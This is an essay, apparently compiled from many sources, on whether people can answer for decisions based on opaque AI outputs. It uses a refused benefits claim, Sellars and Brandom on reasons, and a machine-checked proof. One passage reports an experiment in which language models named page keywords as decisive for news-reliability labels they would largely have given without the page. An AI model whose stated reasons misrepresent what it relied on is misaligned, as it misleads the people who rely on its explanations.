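# Accountable human judgement and opaque AI: grounds, reasons and responsibility

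## The argument for keeping human judgement accountable

People who make serious decisions about others usually have to be able to explain them. AI makes this harder, because many decisions now rest partly or wholly on the output of a system that is opaque, meaning that its users cannot know why it gave one output rather than another. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that nobody can properly answer for a decision that nobody can explain, while others think a system needs no explaining if it is right often enough. In 2004 Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for one part of this worry, which is that someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

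### A refused claim

In an invented case, a man with a spinal condition applies for a disability benefit. He fills in a long form about walking, washing and cooking, and attaches a letter from a hospital consultant. At the benefits office a computer model processes the claim and returns a score of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The office treats anything under 0.5 as ineligible. The caseworker sees the score, refuses the claim and sends the standard letter.

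A week later the claimant calls to ask why. She tells him that his claim scored below the cutoff. He asks whether that was because of the consultant's letter, his answer about stairs, or the part-time job he held last spring. Neither she nor her manager knows, and the contractor that built the model can tell them how well it did on past claims but not why this one scored 0.31.

If the caseworker had refused the claim on her own reading of the file, she could have told the applicant that the rules require him to be unable to walk fifty metres unaided, and that he had written on the form that he walks to the corner shop. He might have replied that he manages it about one day in five. She might still have refused the claim, even wrongly, but he would have known what to dispute.

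Governments have used automated systems, or planned to use them, to decide who gets public support. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reported that Australia planned to determine disability funding with an algorithm that the country's regulator of medical products had neither validated nor approved. South Africa went further with its grant of 370 rand a month for people with no income. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the 2022 rules in many cases treated the results of automated bank and database checks as final, and the number of recipients, once 16 million, had fallen to 5.6 million that year. The High Court struck down several of the rules in January 2025, and the government appealed. Unlike an opaque trained model, the South African system applied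 fixed checks, so critics could identify a bad ground and challenge it. One check counted any bank deposit as a sign of income. Once critics knew that, they could point out that a deposit may be a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else.

### How a trained model produces a score

The claimant's score comes from a very long formula. Its input, x, is the claim turned into numbers: his age, codes for his diagnoses, and his answers on the form. The formula combines these numbers using a great many adjustable settings, w, called parameters or weights, and produces a single number, the score s. In symbols, s = f(x, w).

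A training program determines the settings, so nobody chooses them by hand. Engineers start from arbitrary values and run the program over past claims, perhaps 200,000 of them, for which the office's decisions are on record. For each claim, the program compares the score with the office's decision, 1 for an award and 0 for a refusal, and shifts every setting slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes, the scores fit the old decisions well. The engineers then freeze the settings, and the system scores each new claim with the same arithmetic.

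So the score measures how closely a claim resembles those the office used to grant, in whatever respects the settings pick up. This is different from applying the eligibility rule. If earlier caseworkers judged back pain claims too harshly, new back pain claims will get lower scores too. Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, describes a program that Amazon trained on ten years of job applications and had to shut down because it rated women's applications lower.

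No one writes down a reason at any point in the process. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, observes that deep learning, the method behind the most advanced systems, adjusts "innumerable settings" whose meaning may be virtually unknowable. Even an expert, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), typically cannot tell which pattern such a system has found. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained the same way, to predict the next fragment of text. It could write the claimant a paragraph of reasons, but that paragraph would be another output, and it might or might not identify what produced the 0.31.

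### Advice, approval and action

An office can treat an AI's output as advice, so that the caseworker reads the file, considers the score among other things and decides for herself. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions describes its current trial this way. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing a model to help select claims for review, and that the department says staff will make all the decisions.

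Alternatively, the output is itself the proposed decision, and a person gives it formal approval, or sign-off. For example, the system drafts a refusal letter, which goes out once the caseworker clicks a button. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate, because nothing happens without it, however routine the click has become. They contrast it with a switch, such as a period in which the caseworker may veto a refusal that will otherwise go out automatically. A gate ensures that someone has approved every refusal, whereas with a switch, the caseworker's silence may mean either that she looked and agreed or that she never looked.

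The output can also be an action. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. It might request the medical records, register one as missing, close the claim and stop the payments. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group whose agent sorts, answers and declines dozens of messages an hour. If she checked each one, there would be little point in having the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace how the overseer's task has grown. Someone checking a risk score had one number to assess. Someone checking generated text has pages to assess and no single right answer to compare them with. Someone overseeing an agent has to follow steps that arrive faster than anyone can review them.

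In practice these arrangements overlap. Under the invented office's manual, the score is advice, but the caseworker treated it as a decision awaiting her approval. Chesterman describes a sentencing case in Wisconsin in which the trial judge ruled out probation because COMPAS, a proprietary program, had rated the defendant likely to reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, finding that independent factors supported the score and that it had not been determinative. By contrast, Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision.

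### Five terms

An *output* is whatever an AI system returns, whether a score, a recommendation, a text or an action. Here it is the 0.31.

A *judgement* is a conclusion that someone commits to on the basis of considerations they take to support it. Its *grounds* are the considerations that it actually rests on and that the person can offer in its support. The caseworker made a judgement when she committed herself to the conclusion that the man was ineligible, but it was a thin one, since she had only the score to go on. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) also treats judgement as an appraisal joined to a commitment, and warns that "a well-documented approval can rest on poor evidence."

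*Answerability* means being open to a legitimate demand for one's reasons, and able to meet it. The caseworker is open to the demand, since she refused the claim and the claimant is entitled to ask why, but she cannot meet it. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) sets three conditions for a related idea, responsibility for a judgement: the judgement must belong to someone identifiable, that person must be able to state reasons, and counterexamples must be able to change it. Her refusal meets the first condition, because her name is on the letter. It does badly on the other two, because she can state no reason beyond the number, and neither she nor the claimant knows what new evidence would change it.

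Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the claimant appeals, the forum is a tribunal, which can question the office and overturn the refusal. A person can be accountable to one forum and not to another. The caseworker may account scrupulously to her manager for the number of files she closes each day but never give the claimant the explanation she owes him. Lechterman finds the same split in disputes about the World Bank, which accounts well to the governments that authorise it but poorly to the people its decisions affect. Writers on AI use the word loosely, and some mean only that a person deserves blame.

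*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or be penalised, and it may arise without moral fault. A court might order the office to pay the claimant two years of arrears even though nobody there had been careless. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) distinguishes between having nobody to account for a harm, nobody to blame for it and nobody to pay for it. The arrears would settle only the last of these, and the claimant would still not know why the office turned him down.

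### The four premises

With these terms the case for keeping human judgement accountable runs as follows.

1. Consequential judgements about others must be answerable.
2. An opaque output does not by itself supply the grounds that an answer needs.
3. The AI system cannot be the one who answers.
4. A person can still answer, if the decision is suitably arranged.

Human judgement must therefore stay accountable. When a decision matters to someone else, a person must have grounds for it, be able to present them, and answer to those entitled to question them.

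If somebody must answer for the refusal and the model cannot, the duty falls on people, since even an office can answer only through the people who work there. They cannot fulfil it by passing on the score. Premise (4) makes the duty possible to meet. Without it, the other three would support the more drastic conclusion that opaque outputs have no place in consequential decisions. Chesterman does leave open the possibility that machines should not make some decisions. The argument is worded so that it does not apply to a program that recommends films, and the words "by itself" in (2) allow that a score might contribute to an answer once a person has added something to it.

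Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make the closest published argument in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, a company's automated hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants for a management post, perhaps because of her race and sex. If Herbert, the personnel manager, had rejected her for that reason, he would be to blame, but because the system ranked her, nobody seems to have excluded her. They propose putting Herbert back in charge and having the system only make recommendations, partly because a person who can be blamed has a motive to be careful. But if Herbert cannot tell why the system ranked April last, he cannot tell that he is discriminating when he follows its recommendation, so he needs an explanation of it in terms of reasons. Baum and colleagues focus on blame and propose a particular kind of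 software, whereas the four premises concern answers and leave open which arrangement would let a person give them.

Each premise has opponents. In defence of (1), the political philosopher Kate Vredenburgh told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that people are owed explanations when AI makes decisions affecting their lives, because without reasons they have no basis for objecting. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reply that in most cases there is no such right, because it would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure the benefits its defenders want. Danaher objects only to the premise's generality, arguing that in tragic choices, such as which of two patients gets a ventilator, sparing people the responsibility can be a worthwhile relief.

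Opposition to (2) comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, even if no one can see how the algorithm works. Durán is writing about science, but if the argument also applies to benefits offices, "the model is reliable on claims like yours" might be a good ground for the caseworker to give, provided that the evidence of reliability goes beyond a high accuracy figure. Chesterman accepts something similar for medicine, where patients can receive a drug because of its trial results before anyone knows how it works, but not for legal decisions, which require an assessment of the individual case.

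One reason for (3), given in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that language models produce outputs that people often cannot tell from human judgements, through a mechanism that is not a form of judgement. According to Lechterman, however, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders would call an AI system accountable, though not responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also argues for ways to hold an AI agent itself to account, particularly when its owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies.

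That leaves the hope in (4) that a person can still answer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues think a person can, even for agents. The head of the research group can lay down in advance what her agent may do, inspect what it did and revise her instructions, and she then owes an answer for its conduct whether or not she was at fault. Matthias would deny the premise for machines that keep learning from experience, because their makers and operators no longer control what they do. *No One to Blame* (2026) treats unaccountability as built into AI, through opacity, gaps in regulation and people's habit of deferring to machines. Mitchell and colleagues still see a place for human oversight but doubt that present arrangements support it, because long use of automated systems weakens the skills needed to check them. A caseworker who has approved scores for three years may no longer be able to assess a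 claim without a score.

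## What it is for a judgement to have grounds

The caseworker had a score of 0.31 and could say nothing about what it was based on. According to premise (2), an opaque output leaves a person in that position unless they can add something to it. Whether this is true depends on what grounds are. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, two of the philosophers who have worked most closely on that question, began with judgements much simpler than a benefits decision, such as that something is red or green.

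### The space of reasons

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars argued that someone who looks at a tie and says "This is green" expresses knowledge only if her remark has authority and she recognises that authority. The remark has authority because a listener can infer from it that something green is nearby. To recognise this, which Sellars called "a steep hurdle indeed", she has to know that her saying "green" in good light is a dependable sign of green things. Sellars contrasted this with the "thermometer view", which he thought was half right because it requires only that she reliably say "green" when she looks at green things in normal light. A thermometer is reliable in this way when it reads 20 in a room at 20 degrees, but it doesn't know that its readings are dependable.

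It follows that nobody can know just one fact by looking. To know that the tie is green, a person also has to know something about lighting and about how far to trust their own reports. Sellars concluded that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify, and are able to justify, what they say. He contrasted this with describing the state, as one might describe a temperature.

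This seems to make learning impossible, because if each observation requires earlier knowledge of one's reliability, and that knowledge comes from earlier observations, a child could never make the first one. Sellars replied that the child does not need to know anything at the start. A toddler who says "green" at the right moments has only a habit. Years later she can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence that her colour reports are reliable, and from then on her reports express knowledge.

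### Commitment, entitlement and keeping score

Robert Brandom, in *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, turned Sellars's idea into an account of what people do when they assert something. Someone who says "The swatch is red" commits herself to that claim and to what follows from it, for example that the swatch is coloured, whether or not she has thought about it. She is entitled to the commitment if she has reasons that justify it, and other people may ask her for them. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green".

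Brandom compares this to a game in which the players keep score of what each speaker has committed herself to and which of those commitments she is entitled to. Entitlement is different from truth, because a speaker can have excellent evidence, make no mistake in her reasoning and still be wrong, and nobody would blame her.

Suppose that the caseworker had read the file herself, and that the rules require her to judge what the claimant can do on most days. She first tells him that he can walk fifty metres unaided. This commits her to that claim and to what follows from it, including that he fails the mobility condition, but it does not settle whether she is entitled to any of it.

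He challenges her by asking how she knows. She replies that he wrote on the form that he walks to the corner shop, and that the shop is 200 metres from his home. He disputes neither of these new commitments. Anyone who can walk 200 metres can walk 50, so for now she is entitled to her claim.

He then says he manages the walk about one day in five, and hands her a diary his physiotherapist asked him to keep. What he wrote on the form is still true, but it no longer shows what he can do on most days. If she accepts the diary, she takes on a commitment incompatible with her opening claim and loses her entitlement to that claim.

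So she withdraws it, along with the conclusion that he fails the mobility condition, which had no other support. She still accepts what he wrote on the form and the distance to the shop. If she had accepted the diary and refused him anyway, he could have pointed to the contradiction.

She might regain her entitlement later, for instance if the diary turned out to cover only the month after an operation. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, gives a similar example. Told that Tweety is a bird, people conclude that Tweety can fly. They drop the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, and may take it up again on learning that Tweety has a jetpack. Schaefer argues that Brandom's account allows for the loss but not for the recovery. *Motivating inferentialism*, a commentary on Brandom's larger theory that words get their meaning from their role in inference, objects that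 the work it criticises argues against a straw man. Neither objection matters much here, because the exchange at the benefits office requires only that people commit themselves to claims, that reasons can entitle them to those claims, and that new facts can change this.

### Good reasons, a person's own reasons and mere causes

*Making 'Reasons' Explicit* points out that most people would think of "ought" and "reason" as normative concepts before they thought of commitment and entitlement. But the word "reason" covers several different things.

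A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of a conclusion or an action. A *motivating reason* is a consideration on which someone actually based a conclusion or an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. If the tax will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for it, and it may also be why the government acted. But some ministers may have acted partly because they own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

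People can also act for a reason that is no good. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes in an affair that never happened, so he has a motivating reason but no normative one. Derek Parfit describes the reverse case, in which someone is about to jump into a canal without noticing that it is frozen. The ice is a very good reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate someone who does not know about it.

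A *merely causal reason* explains why someone reached a conclusion without being their reason for it. *Epistemic Reasons II* gives the example of Jessie, whose brain lesion makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion explains why she has these beliefs, but she has no reasons of her own for holding them. Similarly, a caseworker with toothache might refuse more claims than usual without treating the toothache as a reason to refuse any of them.

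A person can also have a good reason for a conclusion but hold it for another reason. Philosophers call the link between a conclusion and the reason someone holds it *basing*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* explains, most accounts require the reason to cause the belief, but this is not enough. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops his tea and scalds his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for it. Ru Ye adds that the reason must cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, which can be tested by whether changing the reason itself would change the belief.

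Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes another approach that is easier to apply. Roughly, a belief rests on a reason if the person would revise or give up the belief after losing that reason. This can mislead when someone has two sufficient reasons, because the person would keep the belief after losing either one, but it still gives an observer something to look for.

It also helps to identify rationalising, which is finding reasons for a conclusion that rests on something else. The minister with shares in the drinks company may make an excellent case about child obesity. If a study then showed that the tax had no effect on obesity, he would look for another argument. However, a reason found later is not always a rationalisation. On Ye's account, someone can acquire a belief first and base it on a good reason afterwards, as long as the reason then sustains the belief.

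### Four tests of a grounded judgement

Putting these ideas together gives four tests, where "the judge" is anyone who makes a judgement.

1. *Support*: the considerations really do support the conclusion.
2. *Basis*: the conclusion rests on those considerations.
3. *Withdrawal*: the judge stands by the conclusion, and withdraws it when something defeats it.
4. *Consistency*: the judge treats like cases alike afterwards.

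Support requires normative reasons, and basis requires that these also be the judge's own reasons. Withdrawal comes from Brandom's account of commitment, and from Sellars's view that enquiry is rational because it "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once". In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom retells Sellars's story about this, in which John sells ties in a shop that gets electric lighting. John finds that ties he calls green often turn out to be blue in daylight. He still feels inclined to call them green, but he learns to say only that they "look green", which expresses the inclination without committing him to the colour.

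Relying on a reason involves applying it consistently. If walking to the corner shop shows that one claimant can manage fifty metres, it shows the same about a neighbour who does the same walk, unless the two differ in some way. A caseworker who accepts this inference on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday, without being able to point to a difference between the cases, was probably relying on something else on at least one of those days.

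A judgement can pass some of the tests and fail others. A caseworker who thinks everyone with back pain exaggerates may refuse their claims sincerely and consistently on that basis, but her refusals fail the test of support. The caseworker who saw the score of 0.31 did base her refusal on it, since she would have awarded the benefit at 0.6, and she would also refuse the next claimant with 0.31. But she could not identify anything about the man that supported the refusal, and nothing he told her about his back would have defeated it. Someone who thinks a model's reliability is itself a ground would dispute the first of these two failures.

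### A parrot, a judge, a nurse and a jury

Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it does not treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", or as ruling out "That's green". It has therefore not committed itself to anything, so there is no judgement for the tests to apply to. Its owner can still use the noise as evidence, as people use the reading on a gauge, but then the judgement and the grounds belong to the owner. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) makes the same claim about language models, which is more contentious.

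A judge has to decide a contract dispute in which both sides have respectable arguments. She tosses a coin, it comes up heads, and she finds for the supplier. Over the next week she writes a flawless opinion, which cites the right cases and deals fairly with the buyer's points.

The ruling has support, because the considerations in the opinion favour the supplier, but it isn't based on them. If the coin had come up tails, she would have found for the buyer and written an equally good opinion for that side.

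Philosophers disagree about whether an argument can give someone knowledge when it isn't what convinced him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer believes his client is innocent of the eighth because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The murders are so grisly, and he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found, that the argument alone could never have convinced him. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed. He held that if the lawyer's belief rests only on the card reading, the lawyer neither knows that his client is innocent nor has a justified belief that he is.

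Goldman's answer seems right for the judge, whose position is weaker than the lawyer's because she had material for two opinions, while the lawyer's argument supported only one conclusion. Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer by allowing, roughly, that a belief can rest on a reason that would have produced it if the actual cause had been absent. That might help a judge who was already leaning towards the supplier, but this judge was undecided.

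Suppose, though, that writing the opinion convinces her. She would now reverse the ruling if a colleague showed her a precedent that undermined it, and when a similar dispute comes up the following month, she follows her opinion instead of tossing a coin. Her conclusion now rests on the arguments, and she passes the other tests as well. But the buyer still lost because of a coin toss, and neither he nor an appeal court could discover that by reading the opinion.

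A nurse on a night shift looks at a patient two days after surgery and feels that something is wrong. His temperature, pulse and blood pressure are normal. When she calls the doctor, she cannot say what the problem is. By morning the patient has a serious infection.

If this was a lucky guess, it had no grounds. But she may have been responding to something real, such as his colour or the way he answered her, and then she could pass all four tests. The basis test is the most doubtful, since it is hard to see how a conclusion can rest on considerations that nobody can name. Paul Moser's account of basing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, allows this. It requires her to be aware that the evidence supports the belief, but not to put this into words, just as people can be aware of being thirsty before they think "I'm thirsty". She might also pass the withdrawal test, if she would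 stop worrying on learning that he had just taken a sedative, and the consistency test, if she reacts the same way to other patients who look like this.

She can also tell the doctor that she has had this feeling about perhaps a dozen patients and that most of them got worse. This comes close to meeting Sellars's demand that a speaker know her own reports are a good sign of what they report. The doctor can question her claim, for example by asking how often she has been wrong. It is a thin ground, though, and she should claim no more than it supports. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, takes from Brandom the principle that the strength of an assertion should match the speaker's entitlement. By that standard she can say "Please come and look at him" but not "He has an infection".

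Juries in the common-law tradition normally give no reasons for their verdicts. Each juror may have excellent grounds for finding a defendant guilty, but they need not all have the same ones. Five may have relied on an eyewitness they found convincing, while the other seven thought the eyewitness unreliable and relied on a fingerprint. In that case it is unclear what the verdict as a whole rests on.

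An appeal court can ask whether the evidence was strong enough to support a conviction, but it generally cannot ask what persuaded the jurors. The jury cannot withdraw its verdict a year later, because the jury no longer exists, and the next jury does not have to follow that verdict. This is a problem for premise (1), since few judgements matter more to the person judged. A defender of the premise can point to safeguards, such as evidence that both sides have heard and challenged and a judge's public directions on the law, which make it likelier that the jurors had good grounds. But the defendant still does not learn what those grounds were, so anyone who accepts jury verdicts as they are accepts at least some consequential judgements without an answer from the people who made them.

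### Does this ask too much of judgement?

The nurse's case suggests a more general objection, that an account of judgement based on reasons fits lawyers and philosophers better than most people who judge well. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can recognise a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot explain how. If judgement requires the ability to justify oneself, much of what skilled people do does not count as judgement, and an institution that insists on reasons may favour those who are good at talking.

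Moral particularists add that reasons vary too much from case to case for general tests. In Jonathan Dancy's example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. For a particularist, good judgement is seeing what matters in the case at hand, and no list of principles can replace that. Consistency then looks suspect, because it seems to require a rule about which cases are alike.

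The best reply is that the tests require less than this. Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* treats understanding as practical know-how. A person who grasps the concept "red" can tell in practice what follows from calling something red and what would count against it, and needs no theory of colour. A judgement also doesn't have to be reached by reasoning. Someone who sees that a tie is green infers nothing, and needs reasons only when another person challenges her or the lighting is odd. In reply to particularism, a judge can be consistent without a rule, as long as she can point to some difference between similar cases that she treats differently. "That book was stolen" points to such a difference.

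This reply works well for the nurse and for Dancy's borrower. It works less well for someone who can offer nothing, not even a comparison with an earlier case or a record of past success. Sellars would deny that such a person has knowledge. Brandom leaves open that someone might be entitled to a claim without having good reason to think so, so an inarticulate expert could have grounds in some sense.

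But an answer requires more than grounds. If the nurse's hunch brings a doctor to the bedside, the doctor can examine the patient, and nobody is worse off if she was wrong. Suppose instead that she has an equally strong feeling that a child's parents are harming him, and again can't put her reasons into words. Her feeling may be a good reason to investigate. But if a court took the child away because of that feeling alone, the parents would have no stated reasons to dispute, even if she was right.

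## Whether an AI system judges and could answer for its output

People ask language models for reasons, though nobody would ask Brandom's parrot why it said "That's red". The models give reasons at length, often with evidence, an objection and a reply to it. If the benefits office replaced its scoring model with a language model, the claimant could have a page of reasons within seconds of being refused. According to premise (3), the system still could not answer to him for the decision. The premise would be true if AI systems never judge, or if they judge but nobody can hold them to account for it.

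### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in his book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI systems only reckon. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the same theme, he predicted "world-changing reckoning systems" but held that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to judgement.

Reckoning means working with representations that people can interpret, without understanding what they represent. A calculator reckons when it displays 48, whether the 48 stands for pounds or patients. Judgement also requires knowing that there is a world the representations are meant to fit, caring whether they fit it, and revising them when they don't.

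Smith gives the example of a computer that copies a file to a USB stick (quoted at length in drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, 2022). Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the trickster's stick and cannot treat this as a different situation, because it cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick the user meant.

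Something similar could happen at the benefits office if a clerk scanned another man's form into the claimant's file. The model would score the claim as usual. The caseworker might miss the error too, but she knows the file is supposed to be about the man on the phone. When he tells her he has never had a heart attack, she can conclude that the file is wrong.

Smith sets a high standard for judgement. He also says people lack judgement when they ignore consequences or justice, and plenty of human office work involves neither wisdom nor much care about whether the form is accurate. He gives no test for which tasks need judgement. drossbucket, a sympathetic reader, could not tell where Smith was sketching a definite mechanism and where he was leaving room for a future theory. Without a mechanism, it's hard to know what to look for in, say, an agent that checks a file against a second database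 and corrects it.

### Plausibility in place of evaluation

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with what a language model does.

| Stage | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | starts from perception and other people | starts from text |
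| Parsing | makes out objects, people and intentions | cuts the text into fragments |
| Experience | draws on memories and learned concepts | draws on statistical associations |
| Motivation | has goals and feelings | has none of its own |
| Causality | reasons about causes | relies on correlations |
| Metacognition | notices doubt and can suspend judgement | must always produce an output |
| Value | has something at stake | predicts the next fragment |

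They describe a model's writing as a walk through a network of fragments. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. They argue that this procedure treats a true continuation no differently from an equally probable false one, and that a "conclusion" is just where the walk stops.

They call the resulting condition "Epistemia". Plausible text replaces evaluation, so readers feel they know something although nobody has weighed the evidence for it. This can happen even when every output is true. A caseworker who accepts a model's accurate paragraph because it reads well has still not assessed its claims.

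The table mixes facts about how models are built with claims about what they cannot do, and those claims need testing. For instance, a model always produces an output, but that output can be "I can't tell from this file". Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to tell whether those words would reflect any real uncertainty in the system.

### How models rate news sources

Quattrociocchi also worked on an experiment that tried to examine the process behind the outputs. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages. Each model had to label each outlet reliable or unreliable, place it on a political scale from left to right, and list keywords that explained the label. The team compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, which rates news sites for accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. NewsGuard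 had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable outlets. The models did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini labelled 32 per cent of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35 per cent. Such mistakes were most common for right-leaning outlets, perhaps because the vocabulary of legitimate conservative journalism overlaps with that of conspiracy sites in the training text.

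Then the researchers gave the models only the web addresses, without the homepages. They measured performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models did almost as well without the homepages, yet in the main experiment each had listed words from the page as decisive for its label. If a model would have given most of the same labels without the page, its labels probably did not rest on those words, which is a failure of the basis test.

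In a second experiment, 50 people and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. They picked five criteria from a list of six, ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and judged its reliability. The comparison covered 27 Italian-language outlets. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents gave more weight to transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look for, while the people gave more weight to emotive language and good writing. The agents rated as unreliable 77 per cent of the outlets that people rated as reliable.

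However, the people's verdicts bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. In this experiment the people were the ones who judged by the surface of the text, so it is a poor illustration of people evaluating while models only imitate. An experienced journalist could also label many outlets from their names alone, and would be relying on knowledge, so the web-address result is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. Loru and colleagues infer the models' methods from the outputs, an inference they hedge in their results but state flatly in their conclusions, and the models they tested are now well behind the best ones. The experiment does support the claim that a system can agree with experts without using the experts' grounds.

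### A person or a whole practice

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible text but object to the comparison behind it. That comparison sets a person with a body, a history, colleagues and institutions against a model without the databases, users and rules that normally surround it. They argue that much of the gap between the two comes from this choice. People also mistake correlations for causes, overstate their confidence and rationalise. Their results are often dependable only because of written records, replication and critical reviewers.

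Cabitza and Colombo say that matching a model's steps with a person's is like matching the movements of a pen with the legal argument someone writes with it, because no description of the pen will show whether the argument is sound. They add that astronomers gain knowledge by using telescopes, although a telescope doesn't perceive anything. They therefore propose assessing the whole practice, from the prompt, through interpretation and checking, to the people responsible for the result.

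They imagine two clinicians who use the same language model. One asks it questions directly. The other uses it through a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires her to verify each statement before it enters the medical record. The model works the same way in both cases, but the second clinician can find out if the guideline doesn't support the summary.

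Quattrociocchi and colleagues had called such additions partial mitigations that may even make matters worse by making the text more persuasive. That is a real danger if nobody opens the guideline, but opening it may still make a difference.

Assessing the practice does not make the model a judge, and Cabitza and Colombo don't claim that it does. It also doesn't solve the problem in the hypothetical benefits office, where nobody in the whole practice can explain the score.

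### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematics is a much harder case for anyone who thinks that only a judge can supply grounds. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. If true, it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

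On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and had no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages a day, reading one would take 68 years.

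A proof in Lean starts from a few axioms and proceeds by small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow. It can check a proof about prime numbers without understanding them.

In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day, the people who develop and use the language certified the proof. They checked four things:

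1. The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people reported.
3. The code proves that exact statement, which two independent tools confirmed.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

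Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a further check in which all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations supporting them.

The proof therefore passes the support test, whether or not Claude judged anything. The kernel would have accepted the same 17 million lines however they had been produced. An output can have grounds, meaning considerations that support it and that people can examine, even if its producer never committed itself to a conclusion. The Lean and Mathlib communities made that commitment when they said that they had "full confidence" in the proof and gave their reasons.

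A human author, however, does not guarantee good grounds. Torres reports that, on the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Masullo could presumably explain what he meant on any page, but his explanation would not make the reasoning valid.

Although Claude is opaque, the support for the proof is in the proof itself, whereas the score of 0.31 comes with no support. A page of reasons from a language model would fall between the two. The claimant could check whether he wrote that he walks to the corner shop, but no proof-checking kernel could determine whether this shows that he can manage fifty metres on most days.

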